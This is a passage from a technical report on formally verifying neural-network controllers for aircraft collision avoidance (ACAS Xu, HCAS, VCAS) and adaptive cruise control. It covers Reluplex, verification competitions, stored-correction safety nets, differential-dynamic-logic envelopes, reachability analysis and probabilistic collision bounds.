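The table is the target function, so a team can count every grid point where a network differs from it. For VCAS, about one point in 20 differs. The count doesn't show how many of these differences are dangerous, because it measures whether points are "correctly" mapped rather than "safely" mapped, in the York distinction. If two advisories have nearly the same score, either may be acceptable.

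The table also stores answers only at its grid points, so for a state in between, the software uses the nearest one. Julian and colleagues think the network's smoother interpolation sometimes works better. In one simulated encounter, the network issued an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and prevented a near mid-air collision (aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). If a mapping argument required the network to match the table exactly, the earlier alert would be an error.

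### Proving a property over a box of inputs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved statements about the ACAS Xu networks for all inputs in a region. Each statement, or property, consists of a range for every input and a requirement on the scores. The ranges together form a box, which the verifier searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it proves that there is none, the property holds throughout the box.

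The search is difficult because each ReLU unit can be on or off. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can settle the question. But as in the search for a network's steepest slope, there are too many combinations to try one by one, so the verifier has to rule out most of them in groups.

It can do this by computing bounds. Take the small network

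g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the property is that g(x) never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 together. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0. For positive x the second unit is off, and g(x) = x, which is at most 1. For negative x the first unit is off, and g(x) = −x, which is also at most 1. Both halves pass, so the property holds.

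Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear programs. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairs them. Only after five repairs to a unit does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Each split tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

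Ten properties were checked on 45 early ACAS Xu networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. These networks give the best advisory the lowest score.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 violations |
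| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 84 proofs |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| 6 and 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 for each | 2 proofs |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation |
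| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proof |

The violation of Property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the team planned to retrain the network. The proofs were slow, with Reluplex taking an average of about 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which it proved Property 1. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors don't guarantee that every proof is right.

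### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports one ACAS Xu problem that six tools solved in 1.7 to 18.7 seconds each. On a harder one, the slowest tool took just over a minute. The problems and computers differ from those of 2017, so these times don't give an exact speed-up, but the networks are no longer at the limit of what verifiers can handle.

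Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place. It passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network's layers, using a graphics processor for speed. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, as in the g(x) example, and bounds each part again.

The contest rules show why a safety case can't simply cite a verifier's answer. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. A mistaken proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input. To discourage mistakes, the organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

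Rounding is also still a problem. In earlier contests, an input that broke a property only within a small tolerance counted as a valid counterexample, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both be marked correct. Under the 2026 rules, counterexamples are checked against the exact property, and those that need an output tolerance of up to 0.0001 are classified separately. However, Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas the reference software rounds. An aircraft's computer also rounds, perhaps differently, so a safety case needs either a margin for rounding or a proof that includes it.

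### What the proofs answer and what they leave open

Such proofs largely answer Kurd and Kelly's objection to networks whose weights nobody can interpret. Katz and colleagues agree that the structure of a large network is "incomprehensible to humans", yet they proved statements about every input within specified ranges.

The objection still applies when a property fails. An analyst who finds a dangerous rule in a fuzzy network can rewrite it, but in an ordinary network a change to an early layer can affect the output anywhere. When Julian and colleagues removed some connections from their large network, the changes in advisories were "sporadic and global". A team that retrains a network to satisfy Property 8 therefore has to prove all the other properties again.

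The proofs also depend on people writing the right properties, because the verifier can detect that a network violates a property but cannot determine which of the two is wrong. Property 2 seemed reasonable, but 35 networks violated it, and the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. These networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

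A property can also change when later papers restate it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes Property 2 as requiring that "clear of conflict" is never the *best* advisory, whereas Katz and colleagues wrote that it must never be the *worst*. The later wording would forbid the natural advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The 2026 paper's method bounds the probability of a violation instead of giving a yes or no. This could be useful when a property fails in only a tiny part of a box, but the bound is little evidence of safety if the property is wrong.

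Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like those of 2017 "only sanity checks", because they don't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over time. A better source of properties is a model of how aircraft move. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks networks that give vertical advisories against rules that earlier researchers had proved safe under such a model. It found an unsafe case that nobody had to think of in advance, in which a network advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute and then reversed to a descent of at least 1,500 feet a minute.

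A set of correct properties may still cover little of the input domain. Property 5 concerns an intruder 250 to 400 feet away, within a narrow range of directions and flying almost exactly the opposite way. Property 7, one of those Reluplex failed to settle, covers practically every input to its network. The box of inputs for Property 5 has about six billionths of the volume of the box for Property 7. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since close encounters matter most, but the comparison shows how much of the domain proofs of the other properties leave out.

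Julian and Kochenderfer covered the domain by dividing it into small cells. For each cell, they used a verifier called ReluVal to determine which advisories the network could give there. VCAS needed 653,600 cells and 52.5 million queries, which took only 5.5 hours of processor time, or about 0.4 milliseconds each, because few units change state within a small cell. HCAS needed 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours. The VCAS cells still covered a smaller domain than the table, extending 3,000 feet above and below the aircraft, compared with 8,000 feet for the table.

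Complete lists of possible advisories can be used to analyze a whole encounter, though they don't establish safety by themselves. Researchers have analyzed the VCAS networks this way to rule out collisions under stated assumptions, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses the same networks to derive guarantees about the probability of a collision.

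### Why the advisory has to jump

A ReLU network's scores are continuous, but the advisory is whichever has the best score, so it changes abruptly where two scores cross. Suppose that h is the aircraft's height above the intruder, in some unit, and that higher scores are better. The scores are

climb: 0.50 + 0.01h
descend: 0.50 − 0.01h.

The lines cross at h = 0. The system advises a climb just above the intruder and a descent just below it. A smooth transition would be worse than this jump, because it would include level flight towards the intruder. If we applied the continuity argument used for fuel flow, that the command must not jump, we would therefore reject a good controller.

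Small errors in the scores can move the point at which the advisory changes. If the network's score for climbing is 0.02 too low and its score for descending is 0.02 too high, the lines cross where

0.48 + 0.01h = 0.52 − 0.01h,

which is at h = 2. If the slopes were only 0.001, the same errors would move the crossing to h = 20. An average score error therefore tells an assessor little about the advisories, because its effect depends on how sharply the scores cross.

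Julian and colleagues found that the best two scores were close in many states. When they trained a network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. They then put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the best score or raised any other, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

The table's scores can jump as well. To keep an alert from ending too early, the table subtracts at least 15 from the score for "clear of conflict" if the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other. A continuous network can't reproduce this jump exactly, and trying to made its scores worse elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data, calculated it with a separate formula, and added it to the network's output. As a result, a proof about the network alone doesn't cover the advisory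 that the pilot receives.

HCAS has another kind of jump. It chooses a network by rounding the time to loss of vertical separation down to one of eight values. As the time falls from 20 seconds to 19.9, the software switches from the 20-second network to the 15-second one. All the scores may jump at that moment, even though each network is continuous.

### What a continuity claim can mean here

A team can make a claim about the margin between scores. Suppose the best score leads all the others by m, and each score has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by a distance d can lower the best score by at most L · d and raise another by at most L · d. No other advisory can overtake it until

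d ≥ m / (2L).

In the example, m is 0.02h for positive h and L is 0.01, so the distance is h, which is exactly how far away the crossing is. Similarly, if every score is within e of its target, the network gives the same advisory as the table wherever the table's margin is greater than 2e. With e = 0.02, the two can disagree only when h is between −2 and 2. The team would then have to show that both advisories are acceptable in that band.

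A wide margin between the network's best score and the next is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training penalty that preserved the advisories also widened that margin. The network can therefore show a large margin where the table has a small one. Julian and colleagues noticed this because designers tune ACAS Xu by adjusting its scores during operation, and the same adjustments changed the network's advisories much less than the table's. They had to include the adjustments in training to correct this.

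A verifier can also check directly whether the advisory stays the same within a box around an input. Katz and colleagues tried this for five inputs and five box sizes. For one input, the advisory could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025. For another, proving that it stayed the same within 0.1 took four hours. Each result holds only near the chosen input. To prove that nearby inputs always give similar scores, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, and in 2017 this worked only for small networks. Until recently, the contest's standard format couldn't express a property that uses the same network twice. According to Ladner and colleagues, the version released in 2026 can handle more than one network.

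Limits on reversals apply to the sequence of advisories instead. Julian and Kochenderfer considered a pilot who may follow an advisory up to three seconds old. The system may tell the pilot to descend below an intruder while the pilot is still climbing in response to an earlier advisory. If the pilot then passes above the intruder, the system reverses to "climb", and the same thing can happen again in the other direction. They found many ways for this to end in a near mid-air collision, but none after they added a rule that blocks a second reversal.

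The rule is outside the network and easy to inspect, but the analysis assumed that the intruder flies level. If an intruder manoeuvres, a second reversal might be the only way to avoid it, so the safety case would have to address that situation before relying on the rule.

Remembering the last advisory can prevent rapid switching caused by noise. Suppose the system adds 0.05 to the score of its last advisory. After "climb", it changes to "descend" only when h falls below −2.5, and after "descend", it changes back only when h rises above 2.5. Noise that moves the reading by one or two units around zero can no longer flip the advisory back and forth. ACAS Xu achieves a similar effect by using the previous advisory as an input. For example, after a weak right turn, it favours right turns.

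The drawback is that an early mistake lasts longer. At h = −2, this system would keep advising a climb even though "descend" has the better basic score. The 35 violations of Property 2 came from the same tendency to repeat an advisory. A mapping argument for such a system also has to cover every combination of input and previous advisory.

### Storing the network's mistakes

A team can avoid many of these questions by correcting the network wherever it disagrees with the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for HCAS and VCAS. They run each network at every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. The stored list is the safety net. In operation, the software uses the stored advisory if the current grid point is in the list, and otherwise runs the network.

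An HCAS network covers 53,792 grid points, and a VCAS network, in the version that includes the intruder's vertical speed, covers about 4.05 million. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks only to pick the best advisory, not to reproduce the scores. They used the whole grid for both training and testing. The networks never have to handle an input outside the grid, so they don't need the held-out data that a valid test normally requires.

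| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 layers of 100 units | 5 layers of 100 units |
| Grid points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point by construction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants for limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues argue that the difference is exactly zero for this system, which is stronger than any statistical limit.

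The guarantee applies only to the grid points. The software first rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so the safety of the inputs in between depends on how fine the grid is. Directions in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 21,000 feet away, an error that large shifts its apparent position by about 1,650 feet, more than three times the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. At 1,000 feet, the shift is only about 80 feet. Comparing the network with the table can't show that the advisories tolerate these shifts, so this has to be shown separately.

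An earlier safety net, from 2021, avoided this problem by using boxes instead of points. According to Christensen and colleagues, formal verifiers checked whether the network's possible advisories agreed with the table throughout each box, and the system stored the table's entries for any box that failed. The software could then rely on the network inside the verified boxes. But the researchers had to restrict the problem to one pair of speeds and a single time value, which gave 304,000 boxes. The networks alone took up roughly 122 to 218 MB.

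### When a safety net is worth having

The method needs a target function that a computer can evaluate at every grid point. ACAS X has one, whereas the target for an engine controller may exist only as examples. The grid must also be small enough to check completely. HCAS keeps its grid small partly by fixing both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet a second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to about 1,000 feet a second. The software has to detect any state outside the grid's range, and some other part of the aircraft has to handle it.

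Replacing the score table with a network reduces memory about eightfold for HCAS, whose table takes 40.6 MB, and between fivefold and sixfold for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues report a much larger reduction for HCAS, almost three orders of magnitude, because they compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X.

A plain array could also return one advisory for each grid point, as the safety net does, using one byte per point. It wouldn't have to store the inputs, because the software can calculate the array position from them. The array would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. But half a byte can distinguish nine advisories, so an array with half a byte per point would take about 17 MiB. On these grids, a team that needs only the best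 advisory would do better with an array than with a network.

A network with stored corrections could save memory on a larger grid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, so an array with one byte per point would take 1.2 GB per network. In their compact format, a correction with five inputs would need 21 bytes, so the corrections would take less space than the array if the network were wrong at fewer than one point in 21. At the HCAS error rate of 0.35%, they would take about 88 MB per network, or 3.5 GB for 40 networks. The flight computer that the paper uses for comparison has only 512 MB, so a full-scale version would need much more accurate networks or better compression.

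The argument for basing safety on the stored corrections is that an assessor doesn't have to trust the network. Even a very poor network, combined with a long enough list of corrections, gives the right advisory at every grid point. The York researchers wanted to understand how a network produces its output. With a safety net, the assessor can instead examine the table, the comparison program and the software that looks up the corrections, all of which are conventional. If the team retrains the network, it can rerun the comparison to produce a new list.

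A safety net makes the table's quality more important, because it reproduces any dangerous advisory in the table. It also removes any improvement the network made on the table. That loss may be small, since the final ACAS Xu networks and the table had almost the same rate of near mid-air collisions in 10 million simulated encounters.

Losing the scores is more serious. When there are several intruders, ACAS X can add up each advisory's scores and choose the best total. It can also allow for sensor uncertainty by averaging scores over several states the aircraft might be in. If one intruder makes a strong left turn slightly better than a weak left, and another makes a strong left extremely dangerous, the weak left would have the better total score. A system that stores only the best advisory for each intruder can't calculate that total. A safety net that kept all five HCAS scores would have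 to define how large a score error counts as a mistake, and would probably need to store many more corrections.

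## Adaptive cruise control: when a safe function makes a safe vehicle

The properties that researchers checked on the collision-avoidance networks came largely from human judgement, and one turned out to be wrong for most of the networks. For a car following another, engineers can derive the requirement from the cars' motion. A command to accelerate at 2 m/s² is harmless 100 m behind a slightly slower car but dangerous at 2 m. Whether the command is acceptable depends on its consequences, so the mapping argument needs a model of the plant.

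### The gap a car needs

Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 20 m/s, the car ahead keeps a constant speed, and the brakes can reduce the closing speed by 5 m/s per second. Braking at a rate B from a closing speed v shortens the gap by v²/(2B), so this car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop closing.

A gap of 40 m is enough only if the car brakes at once. A digital cruise controller computes a new command at intervals, say every 0.1 s, and the car follows that command until the next one. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for one period, the gap shrinks by 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m. The closing speed rises to 20.2 m/s, and braking from there takes 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m. The command is safe only if the gap at the start of the period is at least about 42.81 m.

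For a gap p, a closing speed v, an acceleration a and a control period T, the condition is

p > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2B).

If the car brakes hard enough to stop closing before the period ends, the gap is smallest partway through, and a further condition has to cover that moment. Together, these conditions restrict the network's output for every pair of gap and closing speed. At 20 m/s, they give these limits:

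| Gap | Highest safe acceleration |
|---|---|
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |
| 41 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 42 m | 0 |
| 42.81 m | 2 m/s² |

The network doesn't have to reproduce this table, because any lower acceleration is also safe with respect to the car ahead. This makes the requirement "safely mapped" in the York sense and leaves room to optimise comfort or fuel use.

### From a proved envelope to a requirement on the network

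*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* turns this reasoning into a proof about a network. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that control physical motion. A program in this logic can contain ordinary steps, such as setting an acceleration, and differential equations for how the gap and speed change until the next step. It can also leave a choice open, so engineers can write a control envelope, which describes every command a controller may give in each state.

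The cruise-control envelope always allows the car to brake fully. It also allows the car to hold its speed if the condition above is true for a = 0, or to choose any other acceleration within its range if the conditions are true for that acceleration.

The proof that the envelope is safe rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout:

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

The proof depends on the car still being able to avoid a collision by braking fully. This has to be true at the start, and every permitted command has to keep it true until the next decision. It then remains true after any number of decisions, so the proof covers a trip of any length.

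For example, a car 43 m behind and closing at 20 m/s may accelerate at 2 m/s². After 0.1 s, the gap is 40.99 m and the closing speed is 20.2 m/s. The invariant still holds, because it requires a gap of 40.80 m at that speed, but the car now has to brake harder than about 4.5 m/s². The envelope permits this sequence, which would be safe but very unpleasant for the passengers.

Engineers prove the envelope safe once, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A procedure called ModelPlex then derives a formula that relates the current gap and speed to the new acceleration. The network's output must satisfy this formula for every gap and speed that satisfies the invariant. The requirement doesn't cover states outside the invariant, such as being 10 m behind another car and closing at 20 m/s, where the car will crash whatever the network commands.

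The researchers call this method VerSAILLE and prove that a network that meets the requirement can replace the envelope without losing the safety guarantee. The requirement concerns one decision at a time, so a verifier can check the network alone, much as Reluplex did for ACAS Xu. If the team retrains the network, they only have to repeat that check.

Translating the envelope into a requirement needs care. The published equations of motion subtract the acceleration from the relative speed, but the conditions in the appendix add it. A reader can work out which sign was intended, but a verifier given the wrong one could approve a network that speeds up when it should brake.

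### Curved conditions and straight-line verifiers

The cruise-control condition contains v², so the boundary between safe and unsafe commands is curved. Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. The same researchers developed a second method, Mosaic, to bridge the difference:

1. Mosaic encloses each curve between straight segments.
2. It cuts the input space into regions that don't overlap and lists the unsafe outputs for each region.
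3. It passes each region to an existing verifier.
4. If the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic takes the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks it against the original curve with an exact solver.

The last step, an exact check, removes false alarms. Between 10 and 20 m/s, the braking distance v²/10 rises from 10 to 40 m. A straight line between these points gives 25 m at 15 m/s, but the true distance is 22.5 m. A network that left 24 m would fail the straight-line check even though the car could stop in time. With the exact check, Mosaic reports a network as unsafe if and only if a real violation exists within the chosen input range.

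Keeping the regions separate reduces the number of verifier queries. Directly expanding the formula for one of the VerticalCAS networks could produce 39 trillion combinations of constraints, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries for that network and 20 for cruise control.

### Networks that failed the check

The researchers trained two cruise-control networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards during simulated driving. One had two layers of 64 ReLU units and the other had four. The checks covered gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, and each took between 47 seconds and five minutes.

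The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of inputs. In one simulated run, it made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, and the car crashed. At the assumed braking rate of 100, the car could have stopped closing the gap within a distance of 25²/200 = 3.1. But holding the speed for a single period of 0.1 would have reduced the gap to 2.5, too short for any command to prevent the collision.

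Mosaic lists all the unsafe regions, so the researchers could target them in retraining by starting about 13% of the training runs there. After two rounds of retraining, the network passed everywhere in the range except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. A backup emergency brake could handle those cases.

The proof covers only runs that stay within that range, so it no longer applies if the car ahead pulls away to a distance of 101. The following car needs another controller for larger gaps, and the coverage argument has to show that the car returns to the verified range in a state that satisfies the invariant.

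An airship experiment shows how misleading tests can be. Researchers trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in random wind, and it flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The wind model allowed the dangerous sequences of gusts, but they were so unlikely that none occurred in the test run. Such sequences could be much more common in real weather than in the simulation if successive real gusts tend to blow in the same direction.

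The method also gave mixed results for the VerticalCAS networks. With an intruder in level flight, the advisories were safe after a previous "do not climb" or "do not descend", though the analysis ignored "clear of conflict". After each of the six stronger previous advisories, the researchers found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions per network.

### Following the loop for a limited time

Unlike VerSAILLE, reachability analysis doesn't need an envelope that somebody has already proved safe. It starts from a set of states, such as gaps of 60 to 61 m with closing speeds of 19 to 20 m/s, and calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in a moment later. It repeats this step up to a chosen time. If none of the sets includes a collision, no run from the starting set can crash within that time.

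*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses boxes for these sets. It bounds the network's output over the current box, combines this with bounds on the plant, and tracks the box's lower and upper limits. One simulation with twice as many variables as the original system then covers every run that starts in the initial box, including runs with bounded disturbances.

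The boxes can grow even when the real system settles down. For example, if a state x changes at the rate u and the controller sets u = −x, a starting range of −1 to 1 shrinks to ±0.37 after one second. Over the starting box, u can be anything from −1 to 1, so a tool that treats the network and plant separately lets the upper limit rise, although a state at that limit always moves down. After one second, the tool's box has grown to ±2.7.

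Jafarpour and colleagues reduce this error by bounding the network separately on each side of the box. At x = 1, the only possible command is −1, so the side moves inwards, and in this example the result is exact. With more state variables, they have to bound the network once per variable at every step. They also divide the starting box into smaller ones. Evans and Armellin addressed the same problem for spacecraft in 2026 by using polynomials that describe how each command depends on the starting position.

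Reachability relies heavily on continuity. If the closed loop's rate of change has Lipschitz constant L, two runs that start a distance d apart can be as far apart as

d · e^(Lt)

after t seconds. With L = 1 per second, that is a factor of about 22,000 after ten seconds. A stable loop does much better than this worst case, but the tool has to establish that from its own bounds, and a steep network makes those bounds looser. Jafarpour and colleagues also require the slope of every unit in the network to lie between 0 and 1. ReLU units satisfy this, but a unit that jumps does not.

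On the cruise-control problem, the VerSAILLE researchers compared their tool with four reachability tools, which they ran on only 0.009% of the states. One of these, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three gave inconclusive results. The new tool checked the whole range of states for unlimited time in 124 seconds. The comparison favours the new method because it starts with an invariant that already contains most of what is known about the car's motion. For a plant without a known invariant, a reachability tool may be the only option.

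A reachability result can extend to unlimited time if a later set of reachable states fits inside the starting set, because the same calculation then applies again. The researchers used NNV to try a version of this, checking whether any run could leave the cruise-control invariant. NNV couldn't represent the invariant's curved edge, so they left out states close to it, where a wrong command was most likely to be dangerous. With one choice of settings, the original network passed at gaps between 2 and 3, despite its known counterexamples.

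### Sets that the vehicle cannot leave

In *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) check directly whether a system can leave a set. They use Nagumo's theorem, which says that a system stays in a set if its velocity at every boundary point points inwards or along the boundary. The boundary has infinitely many points, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so if the plant is linear and the set has flat sides, they only need to check the corners of the pieces along each side.

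Suppose the velocity out of the set is −1 at one end of an edge and −3 at the other. If the network is linear along the edge, every value in between is also negative. If it has a kink halfway, the velocity there could be +1, so the kink needs its own check. One check is enough because a continuous network gives the same command on both sides of the kink. At a jump, nearly identical states would have different velocities, and the equations might not determine where the system goes next.

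Jouret and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that steers around two obstacles. The check took 28 seconds for a network with 32 hidden units and 76 minutes for one with 512. The number of state variables affects the time more. They also checked networks with only 16 hidden units that controlled a row of connected wagons. Going from two state variables to eight increased the number of linear pieces from 37 to 8,120 and the time from 6 seconds to 27 minutes.

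Sets with flat sides suit cruise control poorly because they require a gap longer than the braking distance. When the car is on a straight edge p = kv, where p is the gap and v is the closing speed, it stays in the set only if it brakes at v/k or harder. With braking limited to 5 m/s² and closing speeds up to 20 m/s, k must be at least 4, so the car must keep a gap of 80 m at 20 m/s, twice its braking distance. Two edges that meet at 10 m/s reduce this gap to 60 m, and four edges covering equal ranges of speed reduce it to 50 m. The method also assumes that the controller responds at every instant, whereas the VerSAILLE model includes the 0.1 s between commands.

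A barrier certificate is a function that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. Along any run, the function starts at or below zero and can't rise past it, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The boundary where the function equals zero can be curved. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train one network as the controller and another as the barrier. For a car that steers along a line, they trained both on a grid of 256 × 256 states. A solver then has to prove that the conditions hold for all the states in between.

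This proof requires the controller to have a finite Lipschitz constant near every state, so that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting point. ReLU networks meet that requirement. The barrier must also be differentiable, so Zhao and colleagues build it from units that resemble ReLU but are smooth where ReLU has a kink.

VerSAILLE depends least on the network being continuous. The command stays fixed between decisions and the proof considers each command separately, so the theorem also covers networks whose outputs jump. A team could therefore prove that a car never hits the one ahead even if its controller keeps switching between accelerating and braking.

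### Jumps and steep slopes in a loop

Consider a controller that brakes at 5 m/s² whenever the car is closing on the one ahead, and otherwise accelerates at 2 m/s². With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed near zero, the envelope allows both commands. Each braking period lowers the closing speed by 0.5 m/s, and each accelerating period raises it by 0.2 m/s. Starting from 0.1 m/s, the closing speed goes through the values

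0.1, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1

and then repeats. The car brakes hard twice every 0.7 seconds, even with perfect sensors, because each command moves the car back across the point where the controller switches. This would wear out the brakes and confuse the driver behind, but a check for collisions with the car ahead wouldn't detect it.

A steep controller amplifies sensor noise. In the table for 20 m/s, the highest safe acceleration rises from −5 to 2 m/s² as the gap grows by 2.8 m, a slope of 2.5 m/s² per metre. If the network follows this limit exactly, an error of 0.5 m in the measured gap changes the command by about 1.2 m/s². A network that slows down earlier could spread the same change over 28 m, and the same error would change the command by about 0.12 m/s². Both networks satisfy the mapping requirement when the readings are accurate.

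Steepness can also make the loop unstable. Suppose the controller sets the acceleration to −k times the closing speed. After one period, the new closing speed is

v_new = (1 − kT) · v.

With T = 0.1 s and k = 5 per second, the closing speed halves every period. With k = 15, it changes sign every period but still shrinks. With k = 25, it goes from 0.1 to −0.15 to 0.225 m/s and keeps growing until the engine and brakes reach their limits. The loop is stable only if k is below 2/T, or 20. If each reading arrives one period late, k must be below 1/T, or 10. A controller with k = 15 would therefore pass a test with immediate readings but produce growing oscillations in a car whose readings arrive one period late.

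This kind of calculation provides the numerical limit that the York criteria lacked. The limit depends on the plant and its delays, so an engineer can't find it by examining the network alone. Stability also needs to be assessed separately from safety, since Zhao and colleagues found that their learned controllers usually respected the safety constraints but could still have poor stability.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

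When disturbances are random, a small chance of an accident may be unavoidable. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) bounds that chance for the VerticalCAS networks. It starts from a list of the advisories the networks could give in each small cell of the state space, like the list Julian and Kochenderfer produced. It then uses a model of the aircraft to determine the possible outcomes of each advisory and their probabilities.

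The calculation works backwards from the moment at which the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A cell in which they are then within 100 feet vertically gets a collision probability of 1. For an earlier cell c, the bound is

P(c) = max over possible advisories a of Σᵢ pᵢ · Pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Pᵢ is the highest bound among the cells to which that outcome could lead. Suppose one possible advisory has outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they lead to have bounds of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The sum is 0.11. If another possible advisory gives 0.04, the method still assigns 0.11 to the whole cell.

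Large cells make this analysis too pessimistic. In the cruise-control example, take a cell with gaps from 42 to 43 m and closing speeds from 19.5 to 20.5 m/s. A car at the centre of the cell can stop in time, but at the worst corner the gap is 42 m and braking takes 42.03 m, so the whole cell counts as unsafe. The researchers split a cell when its possible advisories or destinations have very different bounds.

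In a test with an intruder descending at 90 feet a second, the first division into 340,000 cells gave a useless upper bound of 1 on the probability of a near mid-air collision for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the loss of separation. With 8.9 million cells, the bound fell to 0.0305. The calculation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the probability was at most 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the loss of separation, and at most 0.0473 if both aircraft started in level flight with no previous alert.

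That figure is per encounter, not per flight hour. If an aircraft had one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, the bound would correspond to about 6 × 10⁻⁵ near collisions per hour. The bound also assumes a deliberately poor response to the advisories, delayed by a second and with the aircraft accelerating the wrong way 20% of the time.

Even so, the model may underestimate how likely persistent mistakes are, because it draws a new acceleration every second. The chance of five wrong accelerations in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, but a pilot who has misheard "climb" as "descend" could easily do the wrong thing for five seconds. Including such mistakes in the model requires another state variable, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

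### When the model is wrong

All these methods prove something about a model of the plant. The earlier cruise-control example shows how much the result can change with small departures from its assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap needed to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s |
|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8 m |
| True gap 0.5 m shorter and closing speed 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 45.4 m |
| Brakes take 0.2 s to respond | 46.9 m |
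| Brakes achieve only 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| All three changes | 60.3 m |

A network could meet the first requirement exactly and still be unsafe in all the other rows, even if the proof is correct. The team can include errors and delays in the model, but it then has to justify the limits it chose and accept larger gaps.

The VerSAILLE experiment assumes a braking rate of 100, which in metres and seconds is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car can achieve. At that rate, a car closing at 20 m/s can stop closing within 2 m. If a network waited until the gap was 4 m to brake, and the real brakes managed only 5 m/s², the car would hit the one ahead at a relative speed of 19 m/s. The experiment demonstrates the method, but a real car would need a new model, network and check.

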